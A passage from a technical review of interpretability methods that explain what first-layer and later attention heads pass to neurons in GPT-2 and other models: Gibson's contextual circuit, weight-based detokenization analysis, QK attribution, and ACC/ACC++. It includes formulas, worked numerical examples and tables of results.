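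The argument also applies only within one kind of text. It implies that D should settle at some value within a legal judgment and within a recipe, but not that the two values should be close. Gibson found empirically that they often are. Gibson substituted "the" at the middle of the context window in 1,000 texts from OpenWebText and computed D for each of the six heads. The values clustered around a common centre in every head, though more loosely in heads 0, 6 and 8. These three heads attend more to stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), to varying degrees, so their denominators change with the proportion of stop words nearby. Program code, which has an unusual proportion of stop words, produced outliers in heads 6 and 8.

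### From six heads to one list of words

If D is nearly the same everywhere, one text is enough to measure it. Gibson chose a calibration text with an average density of stop words, put "the" at the middle position, and recorded one denominator for each of heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. These six numbers stay fixed, and everything else comes from the weights.

The six heads also have similar kernels, so he replaced them with a single median kernel K. This lets an analyst add up what all six heads would pass on about a token x before considering where the token stands:

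```
contribution(j, x) = Σ_h  c_h(x) × ( w_j · W_OV,h n(x) ) / ( scale × D_h )

input to neuron j from the six heads  ≈  Σ_s K(t,s) × contribution(j, x_s)
```

Here w_j denotes the input weights of neuron j, and n(x) is the normalised embedding of x, computed as if x stood at the current position. The scale is again the divisor from the normalisation. It depends slightly on the whole text, but Gibson found that it varies little once the current token and position are fixed, so he treats it as a constant. He calls the result the contextual circuit.

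Each of these approximations adds some error, but the error from approximating the attention patterns is limited. If 5% of a head's attention moves to the wrong positions, the head's contribution changes by at most 5% of the gap between the highest and lowest values it could pick up in the text. If those values are +3 and −1, the error is at most 0.2. This bound matters more for a neuron that depends on a single word than for one that adds up small contributions from many words.

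A word's contribution in this sense is much larger than what one occurrence adds to the neuron's pre-activation. The kernel weights sum to one, so a word with a contribution of 5 that receives 1% of the kernel adds only 0.05. Words with an average contribution of 4 that together receive 10% of the kernel add 0.4. The six heads therefore sum small effects from many words, and a word has more effect when it is recent or frequent.

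The sum ignores word order, except that the kernel depends on distance. Swapping two neighbouring words in the middle of the text would hardly change it. A neuron that relies on these heads can respond to a topic, a dialect or a style of writing, but the output of the heads alone doesn't indicate whether "Texas" followed "not in" or "born in".

### The neurons this method finds

The layer has 3,072 neurons and the vocabulary about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 154 million contributions. Computing them requires only matrix multiplications, and all the experiments in the paper together took less than ten minutes on one modest GPU.

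To find neurons that depend on the surrounding text, Gibson ranked the tokens for each neuron by the absolute size of their contribution and kept the neuron if the 20th largest exceeded 5.0. He chose this threshold so that at least 100 neurons would pass. Using the 20th token instead of the first prevents a neuron from qualifying because of a few outlier tokens.

Gibson's main example is neuron 704, which separates British from American contexts. It was not active on the calibration text, so he identified it without using examples of it firing. He describes it as a detector of Commonwealth English because its top 50 tokens include "Australia", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" as well as "London" and "Dublin".

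Some tokens in the list are spellings, such as "favour", "defence" and "licence", whose counterparts "favor", "defense" and "license" are among the 50 most negative tokens. Others are institutions and places, with "NHS", "BBC" and "MPs" at one end and "GOP", "Iowa" and "Oregon" at the other. The list also includes words typical of either British or American English, such as "whilst" and "gotten".

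Several of the highest tokens are word fragments ("pract", "recogn", "emphas", "summar"), probably because of how the tokeniser splits British spellings. "Recognize" and "realize" appear whole among the negative tokens, so GPT-2 has single tokens for these American spellings, but it would have to build "recognise" from "recogn" and an ending. "Recogn" is then a sign of British spelling, even though both spellings share those letters. An analyst who expected whole words might dismiss such fragments as noise and miss some of the best evidence of what the neuron responds to.

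Many other neurons that passed have lists that are about as easy to name:

| Neuron | Topic | Some of the tokens that raise it most |
|---|---|---|
| 508 | Astronomy | Jupiter, telescope, galaxies, Hubble |
| 899 | American football | quarterback, linebacker, Packers, preseason |
| 1231 | Cryptocurrency | Bitcoin, blockchain, wallet, miners |
| 1498 | Programming | import, struct, config, array |
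| 2687 | Photography | lens, aperture, Nikon, tripod |

A language model, DeepSeek-R1, named the topics from each neuron's top 50 tokens, without seeing any text on which the neuron fired. Gibson instructed it to leave out offensive neurons and those with many glitch tokens, and to overlook a few tokens that seemed out of place. He reports that most neurons above the threshold correspond to particular topics, and that he excluded several that encode social stereotypes. The published list is therefore a selection, and some of the names fit their tokens only loosely. Neuron 1292 is listed as "Health and Nutrition", with the comment "Coherent", although its top tokens include "income", "immigrants", "coins", "rivers" and "apartments" as well as "protein" and "cholesterol". The contributions don't depend on the names, so a poor name doesn't affect the list of tokens.

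An accurate list of words can also be a poor guide to how the neuron responds in ordinary text, because it shows only the 50 highest of some 50,000 contributions. If common words make small contributions that mostly have the same sign, their combined effect may be larger than that of the top words, because common words occur much more often. The contextual circuit includes the common words, but the list leaves them out.

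### How accurate are the predictions?

Gibson tested the predictions against the real output of the six heads. For each neuron of interest, he chose one text he expected to make it fire and one control text. At each position, he replaced the current token with "the", left the rest of the text unchanged, and ran the model. He then multiplied the combined output of the six heads by the neuron's input weights to get the true value. This took a separate run for each position, while the prediction used only the calibration text and the weights.

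The prediction matched neuron 508's response well on its astronomy text and on the control, both of which had typical densities of stop words. It was less accurate for neuron 1710, which responds to religious writing. The prediction was systematically too low on the Bible, which Gibson attributes to that text's abnormal density of stop words.

For example, suppose a head gives stop words a content factor of 1.5 and all other words 0.5. If stop words take up half of the kernel in the calibration text, the head's denominator there is 1.0. In a text where they take up 30%, the true denominator is 0.8. Every word in that text then receives 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the attention predicted from the calibration text, so the prediction is 20% too low. This error rescales the head's output but doesn't change the ranking of the words, so the Bible text could still drive the neuron in the predicted direction.

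On 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText, the median correlation between predicted and true contributions across the context-sensitive neurons was 0.9485. The median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.1426, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

Correlation ignores errors in scale and offset, but unexplained variance as defined here includes them. For example, a prediction that was always 0.3 too low would have a correlation of 1 but leave some variance unexplained. If a typical neuron had both median values, imperfect correlation would account for about 0.10 of unexplained variance (1 − 0.9485²), and the remaining 0.04 would come from predictions with the wrong scale or offset. Gibson mentions a small systematic bias in some neurons and has no explanation for it. Both medians cover only neurons that passed the threshold, which excludes those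 with weaker contributions. Half of the included neurons did worse than the median on each measure.

This is strong evidence that the method ranks texts correctly for these neurons, as long as the texts resemble ordinary web pages. It is weaker evidence for code and scripture, where the denominators differ. Gibson suggests either using a program as the calibration text when studying code, or sorting texts into clusters by their denominators and measuring one set for each cluster. Either would make the predictions depend more on data. The original method already depends on data to some extent, since choosing a calibration text with an average density of stop words requires knowing what average text looks like. But it doesn't need a large collection of top examples, whose quirks an analyst could mistake for properties of the neuron.

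The correlation of 0.9485 is for the contribution of the six heads alone, not the neuron's full activation. The contextual circuit leaves out the direct path, the other six heads and the bias, so a British newspaper article could raise neuron 704's input by the predicted amount and still leave the neuron inactive.

The figures also apply only when the current token is "the". The kernel changes little with the current token, but the content factors depend on it, and the denominators can too. A neuron might weigh the surrounding words differently when the current token is "colour" or a closing bracket, and Gibson's tests don't cover this.

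### Heads that join neighbouring pieces

Some neurons' responses depend on exactly which token came just before the current one. GPT-2 splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", and "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". Researchers call the joining of such pieces in the early layers detokenization, and earlier work found neurons that respond to "Libertarian" as a whole. The broad heads are poorly suited to identifying the previous token because they blend it with dozens of others.

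Short-range heads can do this, but their denominators are far from constant. For example, a head's kernel might give half its weight to the current token, "iens", and half to the previous one. Ordinary tokens have a content factor of 1, so the calibrated denominator is 1. If the previous token is "sap", with a content factor of 20, the calibrated formula gives it an attention weight of 0.5 × 20 / 1 = 10, which is impossible because attention weights cannot exceed 1. The true denominator is 10.5, and the true weight is 0.95. In a broad head that gave each of 100 positions a weight of 0.01, a single token with a content factor of 20 would raise the denominator only from 1 to 1.19.

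For a short-range head, then, one has to look at pairs of tokens. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, did this for the first layer of GPT-2 Small without running the model, except to check the results. They rewrote the score between the current position t and an earlier position s as a sum of six terms. In this formula, e is the embedding of a token without its position, p is a position vector, σ is the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides, and b is the query bias passed through the key weights:

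```
score(t,s) =   e_t W_QK e_s / (σ_t σ_s)     current token with earlier token
             + p_t W_QK p_s / (σ_t σ_s)     current position with earlier position
             + p_t W_QK e_s / (σ_t σ_s)     current position with earlier token
             + e_t W_QK p_s / (σ_t σ_s)     current token with earlier position
             + b · e_s / σ_s                earlier token alone
             + b · p_s / σ_s                earlier position alone
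```

The head also has a key bias, but it adds the same amount to every earlier position's score, so softmax cancels it. Dividing the total by √d and applying softmax gives the attention pattern. This split is exact, unlike Gibson's, but σ_s still depends on both the token and the position at s, so the terms are not fully separate. To plot the position terms, Kamoda and colleagues averaged σ_s over the vocabulary and checked how much its extreme values would change the result.

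The first term shows which tokens a head would pair. Kamoda and colleagues took "iens" as the current token and computed the term for all 50,257 possible earlier tokens. In head 7, the two tokens with the highest values were "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". In head 4, the highest token for "tarian" was "Liber". For "Jackson", the highest tokens in head 7 were the first names "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

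To see whether these examples were typical, they compared each head's ranking with how often pairs of tokens occur next to each other in OpenWebText. They scored the match by the area under an ROC curve, averaged over all current tokens. The score is 1 if every frequent partner ranks above every rare one and 0.5 if the ranking is unrelated to frequency.

| Head | Match with frequent pairs | One of the six broad heads |
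|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | no |
| 11 | 0.81 | no |
| 6 | 0.79 | yes |
| 0 | 0.73 | yes |
| 4 | 0.69 | no |
| 3 | 0.63 | no |
| 10 | 0.62 | yes |
| 2 | 0.55 | yes |
| 8 | 0.44 | yes |
| 1 | 0.40 | no |
| 9 | 0.40 | yes |
| 5 | 0.29 | no |

Heads 6 and 0 score higher than head 4, although both belong to the contextual circuit and spread their attention widely, so a high score doesn't establish that a head joins word pieces. Words that often appear side by side also tend to share a topic, which may be why a head that gathers context favours some of the same pairs. Distinguishing heads that join word pieces from heads that gather context also requires knowing how far back each head attends.

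The position terms supply this information. The term for the earlier position alone rises almost linearly along the text, so it favours recent tokens. The term that compares the two positions is wave-shaped and is also high just before the current position. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms at position 500 and applied softmax, the waves almost disappeared and attention concentrated on the last few tokens.

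Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction with the attention they observed at position 500 in OpenWebText. Head 7 followed the prediction closely, but head 1 did not. They attribute the difference to head 1's token-with-token term. This term affects the score more than position does, giving identical tokens scores of up to about 100, while position moves the score only between about −40 and 0.

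Head 1 attends to earlier copies of the current token, and its score in the table is low because a token rarely follows itself. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies three first-layer heads that behave this way and describes a neuron that fires when the current token has already appeared, provided the earlier copy is far enough back. No fixed list of words could describe the inputs of such a neuron, because any word can activate it when repeated.

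### Which of the six terms matter

Kamoda and colleagues also removed each term in turn and measured how much the attention pattern changed in heads 1 and 7. Removing either of the two terms that pair a token with a position had little effect. One of these terms, which pairs the current token with the earlier position, is the main way the current token could change which positions a head attends to most. Its small effect agrees with Gibson's finding that kernels depend only weakly on the current token, although heads 1 and 7 are not among his six heads.

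The attention term that depends only on the earlier token had a large effect. It gives some tokens more attention whatever the current token is. In head 7 these are mostly rare tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between the term and a token's frequency. In head 1 the correlation was only −0.31. A rare word can therefore have a large influence on a neuron partly because the head attends to it more, even if the word's effect on the neuron through the OV circuit is not unusual.

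The first position in a text has a position vector with exceptionally high variance, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number there. This brings a negative score closer to zero, making it higher than the scores of the positions that follow. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that the first token serves as an attention sink, which receives attention that isn't needed elsewhere. In longer texts, the preference for recent tokens can outweigh the first position's advantage.

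Kamoda and colleagues analysed where the heads attend, but did not trace the effect through to any neuron. To do that, an analyst would multiply what the head copies from "Liber" by a neuron's input weights and by the attention that "Liber" receives when the current token is "tarian". Each head has about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, so the analyst would have to limit the search to the highest-scoring pairs. A head should join "Liber" and "tarian" but not two neighbouring words that are each complete. The result would still not explain how the weights prevent complete words from being joined, which Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge they haven't found.

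Neither study adds up the contributions of the direct path, the broad heads, the short-range heads and the duplicate-token heads to predict a neuron's full activation. Both also depend on features of GPT-2 that newer models have often dropped. Llama and Gemma have no query bias, so the last two of the six terms are zero. Gibson notes that his method would be easier to apply to models that add a fixed or learned distance penalty directly to the attention scores, because the kernel is then the softmax of those penalties and LayerNorm causes no difficulty. Rotary encoding, which most recent models use, does not separate position from content as cleanly.

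## Why does an attention head pass on one token and not another?

First-layer heads read only token and position vectors, so Gibson and Kamoda and colleagues could explain the heads' attention from the weights. A head in a higher layer may attend to a position because of what earlier heads or neurons wrote there. A trace with frozen attention can show that "Scotland" raised a neuron's input through a particular head, but not why that head attended to "Scotland".

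### Splitting a score into pairs

An attention score is bilinear in the vectors at the two positions, so if each vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts, one from each position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain attention in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a method called QK attribution. The parts are features of sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer, rather than raw neurons or transcoder features.

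An autoencoder describes a stream vector as a sum of features, each scaled by its activation, plus a fixed bias b and an error e for whatever it fails to reconstruct. If the index i runs over the features active at the current position t, and j over those active at the earlier position s, then

```
n(t) = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + e_t          query side
n(s) = Σ_j a_j f_j + b + e_s          key side

score(t,s) = (1/√d) × [  Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j)     feature with feature
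                       + Σ_j a_j (bᵀ W_QK f_j)               query bias with key feature
                       + Σ_i a_i (f_iᵀ W_QK b)               query feature with key bias
                       + bᵀ W_QK b                           bias with bias
                       + every term with e_t or e_s  ]       error
```

The terms add up to the score, and the analyst lists them by size. The factor f_iᵀ W_QK f_j is a virtual weight through the head's QK circuit, and only the activations depend on the text. In practice, the analyst has to replace the normalisation with a linear approximation and, in a model with rotary attention, adjust the matrix between the two features for the distance between their positions.

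In this example with invented numbers, two features are active on each side, there is no bias or error, and the weights already include the division by √d:

| | Key: surname (activation 3) | Key: French word (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: after a title (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Query: French text (activation 1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The score is 4.0, of which the match between "after a title" and "surname" contributes 3.0. Removing the "surname" feature would lower the score by only 2.4, because its negative pairing with "French text" would disappear too. Removing both "surname" and "after a title" would also lower it by 2.4. Because the contributions come from pairs of features, an analyst can't add up the effects of removing single features to get the effect of removing several.

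### Which head carried the signal?

Several heads may attend to the same position at once, and most of them may have little to do with the unit under study. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute head loadings, the amount that each head contributes to the connection between two features. For a source feature with activation a_s and vector v_s, and a target feature in the next layer with activation a_t and vector v_t,

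```
loading(h) = a_s a_t × ( v_tᵀ W_OV,h v_s ) × A_h(t,s)
```

Suppose the two features have activations of 2 and 3. Head X has an OV match of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8, so its loading is 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4. Head Y has a higher OV match of 1.0 but an attention weight of 0.05, so its loading is 0.3. Head X accounts for 89% of the connection, so its attention score is the one to explain.

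Because the autoencoders are in every layer, a signal between two connected features passes through only one attention layer, and each term belongs to a single head. For a raw neuron, one would replace a_t v_t with the neuron's input weights. This gives the formula that the frozen-attention methods use for a contribution through a head. Kamath and colleagues report results only for features.

### Is a banana yellow?

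Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to say yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out that bananas are yellow and then compares this with the colour in the question, as they had expected.

Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for correct answers, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. Tracing back from "No" led to a feature for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. The plausible-property and discordant-statement features each fired only in their own version of the question. Both got strong input from the word "banana", through general noun features and some features specific to bananas. The source features differed somewhat between the two versions, but not in a way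 that explained the opposite results.

The head loadings did explain them. One set of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, carried the signal from "banana" in the yellow version, and another set, the discordance heads, carried it in the red version. QK attribution then showed which pairs controlled each set:

| Query-side feature | Key-side feature | Effect on concordance heads' scores | Effect on discordance heads' scores |
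|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Raises | Lowers |
| Red | Banana | Lowers | Raises |

The two sets of heads read similar content at "banana", but their OV circuits turn it into different outputs. A neuron that reads the discordance heads' output would activate when the fruit and the colour don't match. But a trace with frozen attention would show "banana" as its main source, so an analyst might describe it as a neuron for fruit.

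To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow version and changed only the query-side input to these heads, adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one. The concordance heads then attended less from the colour word to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even when the query-side change was moderate. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer. This is good evidence that the heads cause the answer, since the query-side change did not alter the features at "banana".

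Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest this may be because a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, so failing any one is enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1023331 from its size alone. They did not test this explanation separately.

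The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At "23", a query-side feature for numbers that are five apart raised the concordance heads' scores for "5" and lowered them for "6". It had the opposite effect in the discordance heads. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computed the sum.

The eigenvalues of W_QK provide a further check that doesn't depend on the autoencoders. They are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. Roughly, similar content at both positions raises the score when an eigenvalue is positive and lowers it when the eigenvalue is negative. Kamath and colleagues still call their account of these heads preliminary, because they don't know how many kinds of properties the heads can check.

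### Several matches at once

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". With frozen attention, the trace correctly runs from "Sally" in the prompt to the predicted "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted that word over the others.

QK attribution adds two steps. At the first "Sally", a query-side feature for first names matches a key-side feature for titles that come before names, so some heads attend to "Aunt" and copy information about it to the "Sally" position. At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, and the "Sally" position now carries features for both. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of these heads, without changing what the heads copied, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common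 names for aunts instead. They had to remove it in 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate.

The separate matches are easier to see in a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", where the text stops after the second "Mary". A query-side "Mary" feature matches a key-side feature for the token after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles separately match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, are weak. A table of these matches has two large entries on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere, so its rank is at least 2 and no single query direction paired with a single key direction could reproduce it. The query bias also matches general name features, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is. This bias effect resembles the term that depends only on the earlier token in the analysis by Kamoda and colleagues.

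Naming only the largest pair would therefore be a misleadingly narrow explanation of why the head attended to "Sue". The head might still attend to "Sue" in another text where only one of the matches holds.

Papers disagree about why attention heads pick out the right option in a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues studied Haiku choosing among three years for the end of the Second World War, and found that the heads carrying the answer respond to a "correct answer" feature on the right option. Lowering this feature on the right option and raising it on a wrong one shifted the model's answer. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* reports a test in which Llama models read the options before the question. A model can't mark an option as correct before it has read the question, but some models did nearly as well in this order, and nearly the same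 heads had the largest direct effect on the answer.

This means those Llama heads don't rely only on "correct answer" features to find the answer, provided that their attention patterns describe the circuit accurately. It doesn't contradict the result on Haiku, where the question came first, because the same heads could use different query-key matches in the two orders.

### Positions compete

QK attribution explains a score, but what a neuron receives depends on the attention weight that softmax computes from all the scores. Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0. Adding a third token with a score of 3 changes the weights:

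| Token | Score | Weight with two tokens | Weight with three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Second | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Third | 3 | – | 0.71 |

The first token's score and list of feature pairs are the same in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at that list couldn't tell that the head now passes on less than a third as much from this token.

What the attributions do explain exactly is the ratio between two weights, because

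```
log( A(t,s) / A(t,r) ) = score(t,s) − score(t,r)
```

The first token gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much attention as the second, with or without the third. To explain why a head attended more to one token than another, one should therefore subtract one token's list of contributions from the other's. This can change which pairs look important. A query-side feature paired with the key bias adds almost the same amount to every position's score, apart from differences in normalisation and rotary encoding. That pair may be at the top of one token's list and still have no effect on where the head attends.

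Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that, although their method computes the pairs at every position, including the negative ones, they have no automatic way to find the ones that kept the head from attending elsewhere. This limit remained in May 2026, when Luger, Kamath and colleagues presented a tool for browsing heads with QK attribution (*HeadVis*, 2026). They point out that a head could follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. They had examined only one pair of positions at a time, so they would have missed any such rule.

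An induction head attends from a token to whatever followed the same token earlier. In ordinary text, a common word may have occurred many times, so several tokens can compete for the head's attention. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B differ in how they select among these candidates, and that the selection also depends on the context.

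### Looking for the signals that cause attention

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the smallest set of earlier components, writing into the smallest subspace of the residual stream, without which a head would not have attended from token t to token s. They call this attention-causal communication (ACC). The approach developed from their earlier work on GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024).

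ACC uses no learned features. It takes its directions from the singular value decomposition of the head's own QK matrix:

```
W_QK       = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ
score(t,s) = (1/√d) × Σ_k (n(t) · u_k) σ_k (v_k · n(s))
```

Each query direction u_k interacts with only one key direction, v_k, so there are no cross terms. The sum has at most d terms, where d is 64 for a head in GPT-2 Small, whereas there can be thousands of feature pairs.

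To deal with competition, ACC replaces the score with what Franco and Crovella call relative attention on their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*:

```
relative(t,s) = score(t,s) − average of score(t,r) over all other positions r
```

The score at token s minus the average score is still linear, so it splits into contributions. It is also positive whenever s gets more than an even share of the attention. In that case, exp(score) at s is above the average of the exponentials, which is at least the exponential of the average score, so the score at s is above the average score.

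A token can have positive relative attention and still receive less than an even share of the attention. In the example above, adding the third token lowers the first token's relative attention from 2 to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. That is still positive, but the first token's attention weight is now 0.26, below an even share of one third. The two measures disagree because the average counts all competing tokens equally, while softmax gives the strongest one far more influence.

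ACC then looks for the fewest singular directions whose terms add up to the total relative attention. Next, it looks for the fewest earlier components whose contributions in those directions add up to the same total. A subset can reach the total because some of the remaining terms are negative. Franco and Crovella found that the subspaces spanned by these directions were consistently small and that changing the signals in them affected the model's performance. They also found signals that make a head attend to an attention sink.

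### ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, revised the method so that it works with the softmax itself. For a head that attends from t to s, ACC++ does the following:

1. It splits the stream at t into the outputs of the token embedding and of every earlier head and MLP.
2. It projects each output onto each of the head's query directions u_k. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, counting from 0, has about 105 earlier components and 64 directions, so there are about 6,700 candidates.
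3. It calculates how much each candidate adds to the score of every position the head could attend to, including s.
4. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight A(t,s), using integrated gradients.
5. It removes the candidates from the top of the ranking, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed candidates make up the explanation. A separate run does the same for the keys, using the directions v_k. It removes what a component wrote in a given direction at every position, because the attention each position gets depends on the keys at all positions.

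The ranking in the fourth step takes into account what a candidate does for the competitors. Let c_i(r) be what candidate i adds to the score of position r. The method scales all the scores up together from 0 to their real values, and p_r(z) is the attention weight of r at stage z of this process. The candidate's rating is

```
IG_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(z) × [ c_i(s) − Σ_r p_r(z) c_i(r) ] dz
```

The bracket is the candidate's contribution to the score of s minus its attention-weighted average contribution across all positions. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, candidate X adds 3 to both scores, and candidate Y adds 2 to the score of s alone. The scores are 5 and 3, and s gets 0.88 of the attention. X contributes more than Y to the score of s, but its ACC++ rating is 0 because it raises both scores equally. Y has a rating of 0.38, the whole difference between 0.88 and an even split.

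A head counts as attending to a position if it gives that position more than a threshold share of its attention. The threshold is k divided by the number of available positions, with k between 1.5 and 2.5. At the 16th token, k = 2.5 gives a threshold of 0.16, compared with 0.06 for an even spread. Franco and colleagues chose the range because the distribution of attention weights in their models bends there, but they say they have no principled rule for setting k. A lower k gives larger graphs. The greedy removal doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, because the method computes the ratings only once.

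ACC++ traces a whole circuit from one run of the model on the text. It starts from the components that directly affect the correct answer's score, explains each head's attention, and repeats this for the heads it finds.

### What ACC++ found

Franco and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". The other tasks were choosing a pronoun of the right gender and completing a range of years with a later year. The average graphs were much smaller than those from the original method:

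| Task | Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Connections, ACC | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| | GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Pronoun | Gemma 2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| | GPT-2 Small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Later year | GPT-2 Small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
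| | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

The ACC++ graphs are smaller than the ACC graphs, which makes them easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. They matched earlier published circuits for these tasks about as well as the ACC graphs did, which suggests that the extra components in the ACC graphs were mostly noise. Most signals in the ACC++ graphs used a single singular direction.

The recalculation in the fifth step covers only one head's attention and holds the rest of the model fixed, so Franco and colleagues also changed the signals in the running model. Removing or boosting these signals substantially changed performance on the indirect-object task, while doing the same to random signals had much weaker effects. The stream vectors before and after the change had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so the effect didn't come from pushing the model into a state it wouldn't normally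 reach.

Singular directions don't come with descriptions, so a language model wrote a short one for each signal from 100 indirect-object prompts. It based each description on the token pairs where the signal was strongest in a sample of 10,000 texts. In a separate prompt, a language model then judged whether the description fitted these pairs and some random ones.

| Model | Signals tested | Median accuracy of the judge | Signals with a description better than chance |
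|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13,406 | 0.70 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22,223 | 0.60 | 31% |

In an earlier study with a similar procedure, sparse autoencoder features had a median accuracy of 0.76. Passing the test in the last column means only that the judge accepted the description more often for strong examples than for random ones. In the largest and most recent of the three models, more than two thirds of the signals failed even this test.

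### One head, different reasons

Franco and colleagues traced head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which earlier research had identified as one that copies the right name to the output. They used sentences containing two names, in either order.

In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct completion is the second name, "Kelly". Four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the correct completion is the first name, "Justin", so this signal can't identify it. Head 9 relies on more general signals, such as one for tokens in parallel structures that repeat an earlier element. The combined signals head 9 receives at "to"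 point in partly opposite directions in the two cases.

The same head therefore passes on the right name for different reasons, and an explanation from one sentence would be wrong for the other. Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits of many prompts by the signals they used. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M the clusters followed the wording of the sentences. With prompts in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components for each language but partly different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though this comparison involves only six pairs of languages.

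### What each method needs

| | QK attribution | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | The score of one pair of positions | That score minus the average of the others | The attention weight after softmax |
| Parts of the stream | Learned features, a bias and an error | Outputs of heads and MLPs, within a chosen subspace | Each output, split by singular direction |
| Extra training | An autoencoder for every layer | None | None |
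| Tested on | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | The same three models, and mGPT |

If a model already has good autoencoders, QK attribution gives parts that come with readable descriptions, and an analyst can test them by changing one feature at a time. Reconstruction error limits this method, as it limits traces through transcoders. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes prevented Kamath and colleagues from finding out how the "correct answer" features arose.

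ACC and ACC++ need only the weights and the activations from one run, and leave no reconstruction error. But they assume that singular directions correspond to something meaningful. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) proves that these directions align with features under certain conditions, and confirms predictions of this alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia. Singular directions are at right angles, so several features can align with them only if those features are nearly at right angles too. The features in a crowded residual stream can't all be, although the few that one head reads might be. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead compares covariances between queries and keys to look for interpretable low-dimensional parts of the query-key space.

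The two groups used different models and mostly different tasks, so their results don't show which method identifies causes more accurately. The methods could also be combined, because the integrated-gradients rating requires only how much each part adds to every position's score, and QK attribution supplies this for pairs of features. Rating the pairs this way would at least rank them by their effect on attention instead of on the raw score. Neither group reports having tried this.

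Both methods would also need to be extended to cover raw neurons. Kamath and colleagues explain connections between autoencoder features. ACC++ treats each MLP as a single component and doesn't trace what caused it to write a signal, so a trace ends when it reaches an MLP. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so an analyst could make each neuron a separate candidate and trace the important ones back through their input weights. This would add thousands of candidates per layer.

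## How is an explanation extended to many texts and tested on them?

A trace explains one activation on one text. To claim that something typically drives a neuron, an analyst needs traces from many texts, a way to find what the traces have in common, and a test on texts not used to form the claim.

Averaging the traces can be misleading. Suppose a neuron gets +4 from a place name through one head on half of its texts, and +4 from a British spelling through another head on the other half. The average trace shows +2 from each, which is wrong for every text. It is safer to group the texts, for example by which heads contributed, and describe each group separately.

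### When does a head drive the neuron?

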